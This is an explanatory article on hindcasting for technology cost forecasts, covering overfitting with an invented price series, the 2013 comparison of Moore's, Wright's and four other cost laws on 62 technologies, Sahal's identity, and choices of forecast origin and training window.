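# Hindcasting: testing forecasting laws on the past, and why extra parameters can spoil long-range forecasts

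## What a hindcast tests that a good fit does not

A hindcast is usually defined as a forecast for a past period made "using only information available before the beginning of the forecast" (*WGI AR5 glossary*, 2018, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel). The forecaster picks a past date, makes a forecast from the data available by then, and compares it with what happened afterward. Someone who wants to know how well a rule predicts costs ten years ahead can test it now instead of waiting ten years.

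The forecasting laws tested in this way are often very simple. Each is a formula that describes how a quantity changes, for example with time, using a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Gordon Moore's original law concerned the number of transistors on a chip. In its generalised form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. This form has two parameters, the starting cost and the yearly rate of decline, and the forecaster estimates both from past costs.

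Several laws can usually be used to make the same forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six of them on the costs of 62 technologies. Choosing the law that fits past data most closely can lead to poor forecasts, as a small example shows.

### An invented price series

Suppose a component costs $100 in year 1, and its price over the next nine years is $97, $89, $80, $69, $63, $55, $49, $47 and $45. In years 11 to 15 the price is $41, $36, $31, $27 and $24. All fifteen numbers are invented. To make a hindcast from the end of year 10, the forecaster fits a law using only the first ten prices. Year 10 is the forecast origin, the past date from which the forecaster pretends to be forecasting. Years 1 to 10 are the training window, the period whose data the forecaster uses to fit the law. The forecast horizon is the time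 from the origin to the year being forecast, so a forecast for year 13 has a horizon of three years.

A price that falls by a constant percentage each year traces a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it helps to work with the logarithm of the price. The simplest candidate is that straight line, log price = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the year and *a* and *b* are the two parameters. Adding a *ct*² term gives a parabola, with three parameters. Adding a *dt*³ term as well gives a cubic, with four parameters, which can bend one way and then the other. The forecaster fits all three by least squares, choosing the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

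We score the curves by log error, which is the same for the same proportional miss whether the price is $100 or $20. It is the natural logarithm of the actual value minus the natural logarithm of the forecast. Small log errors are roughly percentage errors, so 0.04 is a miss of about 4%. A log error of 0.69 means the actual value was twice the forecast, and −0.69 means it was half. The table gives the root-mean-square log error, which is the square root of the average squared error, for the ten years inside the training window (the in-sample error) and the five years after it (the out-of-sample error).

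| Curve | Parameters | In-sample error, years 1–10 | Out-of-sample error, years 11–15 | Forecast for year 15 (actual: $24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.037 | 0.052 | $26 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.036 | 0.094 | $28 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.011 | 0.93 | $116 |

The cubic fits the training window better than the line, with a typical miss of about 1% against nearly 4%, but it forecasts badly. The price fell quickly in the middle years and then slowed, from $49 to $47 to $45, and the cubic matches that slowdown by bending upward. With no data after year 10 to limit the bend, it gives $47 for year 11, $61 for year 13 and $116 for year 15, nearly five times the actual price. The line misses the details of the first ten years but comes within about 8% of the actual price at the end. Overfitting is adjusting a law to the accidents of its training window, so that it fits well and forecasts badly.

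The example has two limitations. Its data are invented, and the cubic would have forecast better if the made-up price had turned upward after year 10. The cubic's errors are also unusually large, because a cubic diverges quickly outside the data it was fitted to. (The mathematics of why extra parameters do more harm at longer forecast horizons comes later.) But no set of ten prices could have reversed the order of the in-sample column.

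### Why in-sample error cannot choose between nested laws

Setting *d* to zero in the cubic gives the parabola, and setting *c* to zero as well gives the line. Laws are nested when, as here, the smaller law is the larger one with one or more parameters fixed at zero.

Suppose the best-fitting line has a sum of squared errors *S*. The cubic includes every line as the case *c* = *d* = 0, so the best-fitting cubic has an error no higher than *S*. It equals *S* only when the extra terms have no linear relation to what the line left unexplained, which practically never happens with noisy data. This holds whether or not the extra terms describe anything real, so even a column of random numbers would lower the in-sample error.

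The drop in in-sample error due to chance alone can be calculated. Suppose that the straight line is the true law and that each year's deviation from it is an independent draw with variance σ². After a forecaster fits *k* parameters to *n* points, the expected sum of squared in-sample errors is (*n* − *k*)σ². With ten points, that is 8σ² for the line and 6σ² for the cubic, so the expected error falls by a quarter even though the cubic's two extra parameters are useless. At *k* = *n* the error reaches zero, because a curve with ten parameters can pass through all ten points. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of the forecasting textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, warns that a model with enough parameters can always fit the data perfectly.

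In the invented series the cubic reduced the sum of squares by more than nine-tenths. An ordinary significance test, which assumes independent deviations, would have rejected the line in favour of the cubic at any usual threshold. But deviations in price series are seldom independent. A price that is above its trend this year will probably be above it next year too, and a smooth curve can follow a deviation that lasts several years much more easily than one that flips at random, so a close fit is especially easy to get on such data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model costs as a process in which each year's shock permanently changes the price, and they found that this gave better forecasts than scattering independent errors around a fixed trend.

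The guarantee covers only nested laws that the forecaster fits to the same data by minimising the same measure of error. When neither law contains the other, as with a law that ties cost to time and a law that ties it to cumulative production, the comparison can go either way, though the law with more parameters still has some of the same advantage. The gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error is also not always large. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast each day's value of the Dow Jones share index from the day before plus an average daily change. The typical error was 22.5 points in-sample and 22.7 on days outside the fit. That law has one parameter, and they fitted it to nearly three hundred days of data and forecast a single day ahead. Technology cost data, by contrast, often consist of fifteen or twenty yearly figures, and people want forecasts a decade or more ahead.

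So among nested laws, choosing the lowest in-sample error means choosing the law with the most parameters. Statisticians can avoid this in two broad ways. They can keep the whole record and add a penalty for each parameter, which the econometrician Diebold (2012) recommends for choosing between models in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. Or they can hold back some of the data and score each law on years not used in the fit, as a hindcast does.

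### One idea under several names

People in finance usually call this a "backtest", which Farmer and Lafond treat as a synonym of hindcast. Economists often call it a "pseudo-out-of-sample forecast". They add "pseudo" because the data already existed when the economist did the work. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) write that such forecasts "simulate how forecasts could have been generated" in real time.

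A hindcast is one kind of hold-out test, which is any test on data that the analyst kept out of the fit. A researcher predicting house prices might hold out a random fifth of the houses. With a record over time, a random selection could mean fitting a law to data from 2012 and using it to forecast 2010, so a hindcast always holds out what came after the origin. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives about 20% of the sample as a typical share to hold out, and recommends that the held-out stretch be at least as long as the longest forecast horizon of interest. The invented example produced five forecasts from a single origin. A more thorough hindcast moves the origin forward year by year and forecasts again each time. Farmer and Lafond made 8,212 forecasts this way from the short records of 53 technologies.

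In climate science and oceanography, "hindcast" sometimes has a looser meaning. Researchers give a model the known conditions of a past period, such as the winds over an ocean, and check whether it reproduces the waves. This tests the model's physics, but it is not a forecast in the sense above because the inputs come from the period being tested.

Backcasting has a similar name but is a different activity from hindcasting. A planner who backcasts starts from a future that people want, such as a city that uses half as much water, and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This involves no prediction, so no later record could show it to be wrong.

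Farmer and Lafond prefer hindcasting to measuring fit for three reasons. Hindcasting tests predictive power directly, which makes it resistant to overfitting. It also copies the procedure a real forecaster would follow, and it uses scarce data efficiently. They add that out-of-sample testing matters most when the law is mis-specified, meaning that its form at best approximates whatever produces the data. This is surely the normal case for technology costs. Nobody believes that a price obeys a two-parameter formula, and the practical question is how large the formula's errors are at five years or at twenty.

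### A forecast made in advance

Publishing a forecast and waiting for the outcome is a stricter test than a hindcast. Neither uses data from after the origin to estimate the parameters, but in a hindcast the forecaster can already know what happened next.

In her book *Escape From Model Land*, the statistician Erica Thompson distinguishes between direct and indirect use of data. Today's best weather model could take the observations of 1 January 1950 and hindcast the next day's weather without directly using any data from 2 January. But the people who built the model had seen decades of weather. Thompson thinks a current model can hindcast the European heatwave of summer 2003 well only because its developers had learned from 2003 that such an event was possible. She concludes that hindcasts always give an optimistic picture of how well a model will predict the real future.

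"Always" may be slightly too strong. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so solar prices from 1977 to 2009, part of the data that Nagy and colleagues used, cannot have influenced his formula. But hindsight still affected the choice of laws to test. Researchers in 2013 were testing Wright's law partly because it had lasted, and laws that failed early are left out of such tests. Thompson seems right about the direction of the bias, and its size must depend on how much the inventors of a law, and those who selected it for testing, already knew.

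An accurate climate projection is stronger evidence than an equally good hindcast, because no one could have tuned a projection from 1970 to the temperatures of the 2000s. Zeke Hausfather, Gavin Schmidt and two colleagues collected the models published between 1970 and the mid-2000s that projected both future warming and the greenhouse gases and other influences behind it. Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, reports that 14 of the 17 projections were statistically indistinguishable from what followed.

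It still needed judgement after the event. A climate model might have the physics right but the emissions wrong, so the team also compared how much warming each model gave for a given change in the Earth's energy balance. Even a correct forecast published in advance can be right for the wrong reasons. Judged on temperature alone, one projection from 1970 did very well, but Schmidt explains that two mistakes cancelled out: the model was too sensitive, and its author had underestimated the change in the energy balance.

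The bigger drawback of forecasts made in advance is that they are few and slow. Seventeen projections took up to half a century to score. Nagy and colleagues published a forecast of their own, that electricity from household solar panels would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. One such outcome can count against a law, but ranking six laws takes a great many outcomes, so researchers have to rely on hindcasts.

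Anyone who tests a forecasting law on the past has to work out how to keep information from after the forecast origin out of the test, how much each extra parameter can add to the forecast error as the horizon grows, and how far to trust a law's future forecasts when it would have done well in the past.

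## A contest of six cost laws on 62 technologies

By 2013 engineers and economists had been proposing formulas for falling costs for more than seventy years, but forecasters had little evidence about which to use. Nagy and colleagues call their contest the first statistically rigorous comparison of such formulas.

### The formulas

Let *y* be the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year *t*, *q* the number of units made that year, and *x* the total made up to and including that year, so *x* − *q* is the number made before year *t*. The parameters *a*, *b* and *c* take different values for each law and each technology. The table omits the noise term in each formula.

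| Law | Formula | Parameters | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | log *y* = *b* + *at* | 2 | time |
| Wright | log *y* = *b* + *a* log *x* | 2 | cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | log *y* = *b* + *a* log(*x* − *q*) | 2 | cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | log *y* = *b* + *a* log *q* | 2 | this year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | log *y* = *b* + *a* log *q* + *c* log(*x* − *q*) | 3 | this year's production and all earlier production |
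| Nordhaus | log *y* = *b* + *at* + *c* log *x* | 3 | time and cumulative production |

Moore's law makes progress inexorable, however much anyone produces or spends on research.

Under Wright's law, the cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If the exponent *a* is −0.32, for example, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.32, or about 0.80, a 20% fall. People usually interpret this as learning by doing, meaning that an industry gets better at making something by making it. Cumulative production is a proxy for its total effort so far. The lagged version leaves the current year's output out of cumulative production.

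Goddard attributed falling costs to economies of scale, so in Goddard's formula cost depends only on the current year's output. Wright's law uses cumulative production, which can never go down. If output shrank, cost would rise under Goddard's law but keep falling, more slowly, under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues could not test this difference properly because output rarely fell by much in their data.

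The other two laws combine simpler ones. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC), who had studied cost reductions at a large chemical producer, used both current and past output. The economist William Nordhaus used both time and cumulative production. Each law has three parameters and includes two simpler laws as special cases. The Nordhaus law becomes Moore's law when *c* is zero and Wright's law when *a* is zero. The SKC law similarly reduces to Goddard's law or lagged Wright. Because the three-parameter laws always fit the data at least as closely as the simpler laws they include, only forecasts can show whether the extra term helps.

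### The data and the hindcasts

The team used every series it could find that gave a cost or price per unit together with yearly production, and that ran for at least ten years with no gaps. The unit also had to keep the same function throughout. The 62 series that qualified are between 10 and 39 years long and cover products as different as beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels.

Unit cost is a crude measure. A transistor on a modern chip performs quite differently from one sold separately in the 1960s, but the formulas treat them as the same product. The series also contain measurement errors of unknown size. Nagy and colleagues hope that the biases across many independent series will be random, not systematic. At least one bias seems systematic, though, because researchers mostly publish cost histories of technologies that succeeded. This probably makes all six laws look more accurate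 than they are, since all were fitted to products with steadily growing sales, but there is no obvious reason why it should change their order much.

For each technology and each origin, the team fitted every law by ordinary least squares to all the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. The forecasts continue the fitted line rather than starting from the latest observed cost. The next section covers the effects of this choice. The score is the log error in base ten, so a factor of two is 0.30 (0.69 in natural logs).

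Moore's law forecasts a technology's cost in a given year, while Wright's law forecasts its cost at a given level of cumulative production. A hindcast of Wright's law uses the production level that the technology actually reached. A forecaster working at the time would have had to forecast production as well, and would have got some of that wrong. The laws that use production therefore had an advantage over Moore's law in this contest.

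### Ranking the laws

Averaging the errors would not have ranked the laws fairly. Errors grow with the forecast horizon, and they are far from independent. Forecasts for the year 2000 made from 1990 and from 1991 rest on almost the same data, and an unusual price in 2000 would spoil both under every law. A 39-year series also has hundreds of pairs of origin and target year, compared with a few dozen at most for a ten-year series.

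So the team built a statistical model of the errors themselves. After trying a range of transformations, it chose the square root of the absolute log error, because this grew roughly in a straight line with the horizon. The model is

√|log error| = (*α*<sub>law</sub> + *α*<sub>tech</sub>) + (*β*<sub>law</sub> + *β*<sub>tech</sub>) × horizon + deviation.

The intercept *α*<sub>law</sub> measures how large a law's errors are at the start, and the slope *β*<sub>law</sub> measures how quickly they grow. The terms marked "tech" adjust both numbers for each technology, because some products are easier to forecast than others whichever law is used.

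Fitting a separate intercept and slope for every technology under every law would have taken 620 parameters. The team used 16. Ten are the intercepts and slopes of five laws (it had already dropped the Nordhaus law, for reasons explained below). The team assumed that the technologies' adjustments, which statisticians call random effects, come from a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, and estimated only the spread of that curve, which takes three parameters. The last three parameters describe how large the deviations are and how quickly the correlation between two of them fades as their origins and target years move apart. The team fitted this model to 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each law.

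### What came out

The five laws did about equally well. Their intercepts all lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and their slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. Nagy and colleagues summarise this as a root error that grows by about 2.5% a year, meaning that the square root of the log error rises by about 0.025 each year. The error in the cost itself therefore grows faster and faster. With an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, the typical error is about 10% one year ahead and 23% five years ahead. At ten years it is a factor of about 1.5, and at twenty years a factor of nearly 3.

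The differences between the laws show up at different horizons:

- Goddard's law was worse at short horizons. Its intercept was significantly higher than that of every other law, at the 5% level.
- The SKC law was worse at long horizons. Its slope was significantly steeper than those of Wright, lagged Wright and Goddard.
- Moore's law was also somewhat worse at long horizons. Its slope was on the borderline of being significantly steeper than Wright's.

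On this basis the paper puts Wright's law first, with Moore's law "not far behind", but the lead is slight. Comparing both intercept and slope for each of the ten pairs of five laws makes twenty comparisons, so chance would produce about one borderline result even if the laws were equally good. The findings against Goddard and SKC are firmer, because each lost to several rivals. The long-horizon results also depend on relatively few technologies, since only a series longer than twenty years can be used to test a forecast twenty years ahead. The longest series in the data are those for primary aluminium, primary magnesium, memory chips and transistors.

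The accuracy of a cost forecast depended much more on the technology than on the law. The adjustments to the intercept ran from about −0.10 to 0.17 across technologies, and the adjustments to the slope from about −0.018 to 0.015. Both ranges are eight or nine times as wide as the ranges across laws. With the intercept held at 0.175, the typical error twenty years ahead rises from a factor of 2.7 with the best law's slope to a factor of 3.5 with the worst. Across the technologies' slopes, it rises from about 26% for the most predictable technology to a factor of almost 9 for the least predictable. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

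### How strong is the evidence of overfitting?

The two laws with three parameters were the Nordhaus law, which the team removed, and the SKC law, whose error grew fastest. One would expect this pattern from overfitting, but the evidence of it differs between the two laws.

The Nordhaus law fitted the training windows well but produced large and inconsistent errors out of sample, which Nagy and colleagues call "a signature of over-fitting". They removed it before fitting the error model, so it has no intercept or slope to compare with those of the other laws.

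The SKC law failed differently, forecasting about as well as the others at first and then gradually falling behind. The paper says only that the team believes SKC "performs worse at long times because it has an extra parameter", and reports no test of this explanation. One test would be to generate artificial cost series from Wright's law, fit the SKC law to them, and check whether its forecasts deteriorate by the same amount. Another would be to check whether the gap closes with a longer training window, as it should if the problem is estimating too many parameters from too little data.

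The results give some support to the belief that extra parameters can spoil long-range forecasts. SKC's errors grew significantly faster than those of Goddard and lagged Wright, the two laws nested in it. Adding a term to either law made long-range forecasts worse, whereas a term that captured something real and stable should have made them better. But Moore's law, which has only two parameters, was also relatively poor at long horizons. The paper does not list SKC's errors as growing significantly faster than Moore's. The number of parameters therefore can't fully explain how the laws ranked at long horizons.

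Later authors have cited the result more confidently than the paper states it. A footnote in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2013 contest for the general claim that fitting more than one parameter to short series often makes forecasts worse. They count only the slope as a parameter, since their version of the laws has no intercept to estimate. The claim may well be right, but the 2013 contest supports it with only two laws, one of which failed clearly and the other modestly.

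### Sahal's identity

It is odd that Moore's and Wright's laws should forecast almost equally well, when one makes cost depend on the calendar and the other on production. Devendra Sahal had pointed out a reason in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, at rate *m*, and cumulative production grows exponentially, at rate *g*:

log *y* = log *B* − *mt*  and  log *x* = log *A* + *gt*.

The production equation can be rearranged to give *t* = (log *x* − log *A*)/*g*. Substituting this into the cost equation gives

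log *y* = [log *B* + (*m*/*g*) log *A*] − (*m*/*g*) log *x*.

The term in square brackets is a constant, so this is Wright's law with exponent *m*/*g*. When production grows exponentially, any technology that follows Moore's law also follows Wright's, and vice versa, so no amount of cost data could show which law is correct.

In the solar panel data of Lafond and colleagues, for example, the logarithm of cost fell on average by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Sahal's identity gives an exponent of 0.121/0.318, or 0.38. Estimating the exponent directly from costs and production also gives 0.38, so cost fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

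Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of their technologies, although the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. When they estimated *m*, *g* and the Wright exponent separately for each technology, the exponents clustered tightly around *m*/*g*. They regard this regularity in production as a discovery in its own right, and it explains why the contest was so close.

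The identity also applies to the other laws. If cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, annual production and lagged cumulative production grow at the same rate, so Goddard's law and lagged Wright also reduce to Moore's law. All four two-parameter laws then become the same straight line against time. In each three-parameter law, the two variables are almost perfectly correlated. With exactly exponential production, the data determine only the sum *a* + *cg* in the Nordhaus law, not the separate values of *a* and *c*, which seriously harms forecasts once production growth speeds up or slows down.

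The combined law comes from *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2009), which was a warning about learning curves rather than an attempt to find a better forecasting formula. Nordhaus had seen the problem of separating the two influences. He argued that estimates of how much costs fall through learning will generally be too high, and showed in two empirical tests that they change when the specification changes.

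### A second test on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues, again including Farmer, repeated the comparison between Wright's and Moore's laws in 2017. They used most of the same database, excluding very long series and near-duplicates, for a total of 51 technologies.

This study modeled yearly changes in cost instead of levels. In its version of Wright's law, the change in log cost is a constant times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. In its version of Moore's law, the change in log cost is a constant plus a shock. Each forecast started from the latest observed cost, used six years of data (five yearly changes) for training, and extended up to twenty years ahead. The study divided each error by an estimate of how volatile that technology's costs were, so that transistors, whose log cost fell by about 0.5 a year with large swings, would not outweigh beer, whose log cost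 fell by 0.036 a year.

They also had to estimate production from before the records began, because adding up only the recorded years makes cumulative production look too small at the start and its growth too fast. They assumed that output had grown at the same average rate before the records as during them. This correction is very large for slow-growing products such as milk, and they say the method is largely untested.

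Wright's law came out only slightly ahead. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, and the authors do not put much weight on it. Wright's and Moore's laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a similar result from a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies. Methods derived from both laws tended to forecast slower cost reductions than occurred, and so did expert panels.

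As in the 2013 contest, the hindcasts of Wright's law used the production that actually took place. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this and expected it to help Wright's law. It helped very little, and they derived a formula that explains why.

The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts. One comes from future shocks, which nobody can forecast. The other comes from having estimated the slope from a few years of data. If Wright's law is true, the shocks affect both laws equally when the noise is the same size, and the whole difference lies in the estimation part. For Wright's law that part is the same as for Moore's, multiplied by

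*r*² / (*r*² + *σ*²),

where *r* is the average yearly growth of log cumulative production and *σ* is the standard deviation of that growth. (This assumes that average growth is the same after the origin as before it.) When growth is perfectly steady, *σ* is zero, the factor is 1, and the two laws have identical errors. When growth is erratic, the factor is smaller and Wright's law does better. The reason is that a forecaster can measure the effect of production on cost much more precisely if production sometimes races ahead and sometimes stalls.

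In this data set the factor is usually close to 1. For ammonia, with *r* = 0.102 and *σ* = 0.007, it is above 0.99. With six years of training data and a ten-year horizon, Wright's law would have a typical error about 0.2% smaller than Moore's, a difference no hindcast could detect. The cumulative production of wind turbines grew much more unevenly, with *r* = 0.357 and *σ* = 0.337, which gives a factor of 0.53 and an error about 17% smaller than Moore's. Sahal's identity is also much less accurate for wind turbines, where the ratio of the two growth rates is 0.11 but the directly estimated exponent is 0.07.

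Cumulative production is so smooth partly because it is a running total, so one bad year of sales barely affects it. Lafond and colleagues worked out that if annual production grows at rate *g* with volatility *σ*<sub>q</sub>, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately *σ*<sub>q</sub> times the square root of tanh(*g*/2). If production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%. Wright's law uses cumulative production where Moore's uses time, so this smoothing removes most of the variation that could distinguish the two laws.

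### Alberth's contrary result

An earlier hindcast, Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (2008), tested both time and cumulative capacity as explanations of cost and found forecasts from cumulative capacity "vastly superior". The 2013 and 2017 results did not show such a large advantage.

The previous year's working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), does not test time as a predictor but sets out the method for Wright's law. It covers 12 technologies, including gas turbines, solar panels, Brazilian ethanol, the Ford Model T, memory chips and several plastics. The procedure fits a line to the first two data points, makes forecasts, adds the next data point and repeats. Horizons are measured in doublings of cumulative production, from one to six, and one doubling typically took between two and six years. There were up to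 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, but only four technologies had records long enough for forecasts six doublings ahead.

Lafond and colleagues note the disagreement and the difference in horizons but do not trace the cause, so what follows is conjecture. If the published test of time followed the same procedure, several of its features could have put a time trend at a disadvantage.

The most likely cause seems to be the choice of technologies. Alberth wanted products that were still in their growth phase, with enough data to forecast at least three doublings where possible. Cumulative production of such products often grows very unevenly. Early on, a single year's output can double or triple the total so far, while later the same output hardly changes it. Sahal's identity fails when growth is this uneven, and the laws then make different forecasts. Laser diodes, one of Alberth's 12 technologies,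 went through 13 doublings in twelve years, and in the 2017 data their cumulative production grew the most erratically of all 51 technologies. They were also one of the four technologies that supplied the longest forecasts.

Starting from two data points would make this worse for Moore's law. A line through two early prices, taken while production was growing very fast, may fall so steeply that extending it over many years gives unrealistically low costs. Wright's law is less prone to this error because it attributes the early fall to the rapid growth in production and forecasts a slower fall when production slows down.

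How Alberth pooled the errors may also matter. With only 12 technologies, two or three fast-growing ones can determine the result, whereas the 2013 and 2017 data include many chemicals whose production grew smoothly. Alberth's result could therefore be correct for young technologies with irregular growth, and the later results for the average technology in the database. It is hard to be confident of this because the sample is small, and Alberth warned that the 12 were not representative.

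### Where the two laws would part

The two laws produce very similar hindcasts but give very different advice. If producing more of something causes its cost to fall, a government can make solar power cheaper by subsidising it. If the cost falls with time regardless of production, the subsidy would not have this effect. Nagy and colleagues consider what would happen if solar production suddenly grew faster. Under Wright's law the cost should then fall faster, while under Moore's law it should keep falling at the same rate. The researchers say that determining which law is right would require enough examples in which production does not grow exponentially, which their database lacks.

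Such examples should become more common as technologies mature. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, observe that many technologies spread along S-curves, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Once output levels off, cumulative production grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the cost should fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same percentage rate under Moore's.

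The limited evidence on such cases is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where experience, measured by the number of patents each year, did not grow exponentially. Costs in those fields still fell exponentially, which favours Moore's law if patents are a fair measure of experience. Nagy and colleagues cite their earlier finding that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's at horizons longer than their data could test.

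## Setting up the test: origins, training windows and starting points

Nagy and colleagues in 2013 and Lafond and colleagues in 2017 tested Moore's and Wright's laws on much the same data, but with different training windows and starting points. Such choices affect the size and number of the errors and what question they can be used to answer. Tashman reviewed these choices in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000) and complained that researchers had paid attention to which series they used and how they measured error, but had not formally analysed the design of the test, which made studies hard to replicate or compare.

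### One origin or many

The simplest design has a single forecast origin. For one series, this gives one forecast at each horizon, so an unusual year can decide the result. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common mistakes in testing forecasts, also notes that the only way to get more errors to average from one origin is to forecast further ahead. The average then mixes forecasts one step ahead, which depend mostly on recent fluctuations, with forecasts 400 steps ahead, which depend mostly on the trend and the seasons.

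A single origin still suits forecasting competitions, because the organisers can keep the outcomes secret so that no entrant can tune a method to them. If the competition has many series that end on different dates, unusual conditions on any one date also affect the results less.

Someone testing a law on a few dozen short cost records has neither advantage, and normally moves the origin forward one year at a time, which is called a rolling origin. For individual series, Tashman recommends using a rolling origin and re-estimating the parameters at each origin. Machine learning tests often keep the old parameters and only feed in the new data, because refitting a large model is slow. A cost law with two parameters takes almost no time to refit, and a real forecaster would refit it every year.

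The origins need not be consecutive. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares forecasting methods on 38 houses, using 48 origins spaced seven days apart and forecasting the next 30 days from each. That makes 54,720 forecasts for each method. Because of the seven-day spacing, every origin is a Sunday and every forecast one day ahead is for a Monday, so the one-day scores do not measure how well the methods predict a weekend.

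For short series, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends k-fold cross-validation, which ignores time order, provided that the analyst has first dealt with trends and correlated errors. The analyst splits the record at random into, say, five parts and predicts each part from the other four, so every data point serves for both fitting and testing. This method seems a poor choice for long-range cost forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly cost changes are positively correlated, so a year of fast decline tends to be followed by another. Filling gaps in the middle of a record also does not test how far costs can stray from a trend in ten years.

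### A fixed or an expanding window

As the origin moves forward, the training window can either grow or stay the same length. An expanding window always starts at the beginning of the record, so each new origin adds a year of data. A fixed-length window drops its oldest year whenever it gains a new one. (Its usual name is a "rolling window", which is easy to confuse with a rolling origin. Both designs have a rolling origin.)

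Nagy and colleagues used an expanding window. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a paper on retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners also use one, particularly with short series, because it uses the whole history. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends the window that best mimics how people will use the forecasts. If a company will refit its model every month to all its data, the test should do the same.

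An expanding window makes it harder to see how errors grow with the horizon. If a record covers 20 years and each fit needs at least six years of data, forecasts one year ahead use windows of 6 to 19 years. Forecasts ten years ahead can only start in the first half of the record, so their windows are 6 to 10 years long. Long-range forecasts are therefore worse partly because they are fitted to less data, and not only because they look further ahead. Every law in the 2013 contest was fitted to the same windows, so this did not favour any of them directly. But a short window does more harm to the forecasts of a law with more parameters, which may partly explain why the SKC law fell behind at long horizons.

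A fixed-length window avoids the problem because every forecast uses the same amount of data. This let Farmer and Lafond derive one formula for the expected error at each horizon and pool the errors of many technologies. The drawback is that the window discards older data, which a real forecaster would do only after concluding that the data had become misleading.

### How long the window should be

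A longer window gives better estimates of the parameters but leaves fewer years to forecast. The trade-off is severe for short records. If a record has *T* years and each fit uses *m* yearly changes (so *m* + 1 years of data), the number of forecasts at a horizon of *h* years is *T* − *m* − *h*. Adding up all the horizons gives (*T* − *m* − 1)(*T* − *m*)/2 forecasts. For a 20-year record:

| Yearly changes in each fit | All forecasts | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
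|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Farmer and Lafond chose a training window of five changes, which they call "admittedly very small", because it gave them many forecasts to test. It allowed 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

These counts overstate the evidence because the forecasts overlap. In the 20-year record, the five ten-year forecasts start in years 6 to 10 and end in years 16 to 20, so all five cover years 10 to 16. Neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten forecast years and four of the five changes used to fit them. If the yearly shocks are independent, the errors of neighbouring forecasts have a correlation of 0.77, and the five together measure the typical squared error about as well as two independent forecasts would. Two ten-year tests that share no yearly changes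 would need a 31-year record. The errors of the 14 one-year forecasts, however, are nearly uncorrelated.

Long records also account for a disproportionate share of the forecasts. The longest in Farmer and Lafond's data covers 79 years of American milk. By their formula, it yields 2,701 of the 8,212 possible forecasts, a third of the total from one of 53 products. Limiting the horizon to 20 years cuts milk's share to about a fifth. They found that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results.

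They then repeated the hindcasts with longer windows, and the errors fell steadily as the window grew from 4 changes to 16. They limited the main test to 16 because fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for longer windows, but extending it to 35, with only five technologies left, gave similar results. The errors fell about as much as they would if each technology's drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost, were constant. If drift is constant, the longest available window is best, and they used all 33 recorded changes to forecast solar module prices.

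Some of the improvement comes from the scoring. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes, which they estimated from the same window. With only five changes, the estimate is often far too low, which makes the scaled error enormous. In the simplest version of their model, this doubles the average squared score for five-change windows but adds only 15% for sixteen-change windows. One year ahead, lengthening the window from five to sixteen changes should halve the score, although the squared error of the forecast itself should fall by only 11%. Ten years ahead, the forecast's own squared error should fall by 46%, because a mistake in the estimated drift adds to the error every year.

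A shorter window is better when the trend has changed enough. Suppose the logarithm of a cost fell by 0.05 a year until five years ago and has fallen by 0.10 a year since, with a volatility of 0.10. A window of five yearly changes covers only the current trend, but chance gives its estimate of the drift a typical error of 0.045. A ten-change window averages the old and new trends, so it tends to estimate a fall of 0.075 a year. Its typical error is still smaller, at 0.040, because the yearly shocks cancel out better over ten years than over five. But if the cost had been flat before the change, the ten-change window would have a typical error of 0.059, and the shorter window would be better.

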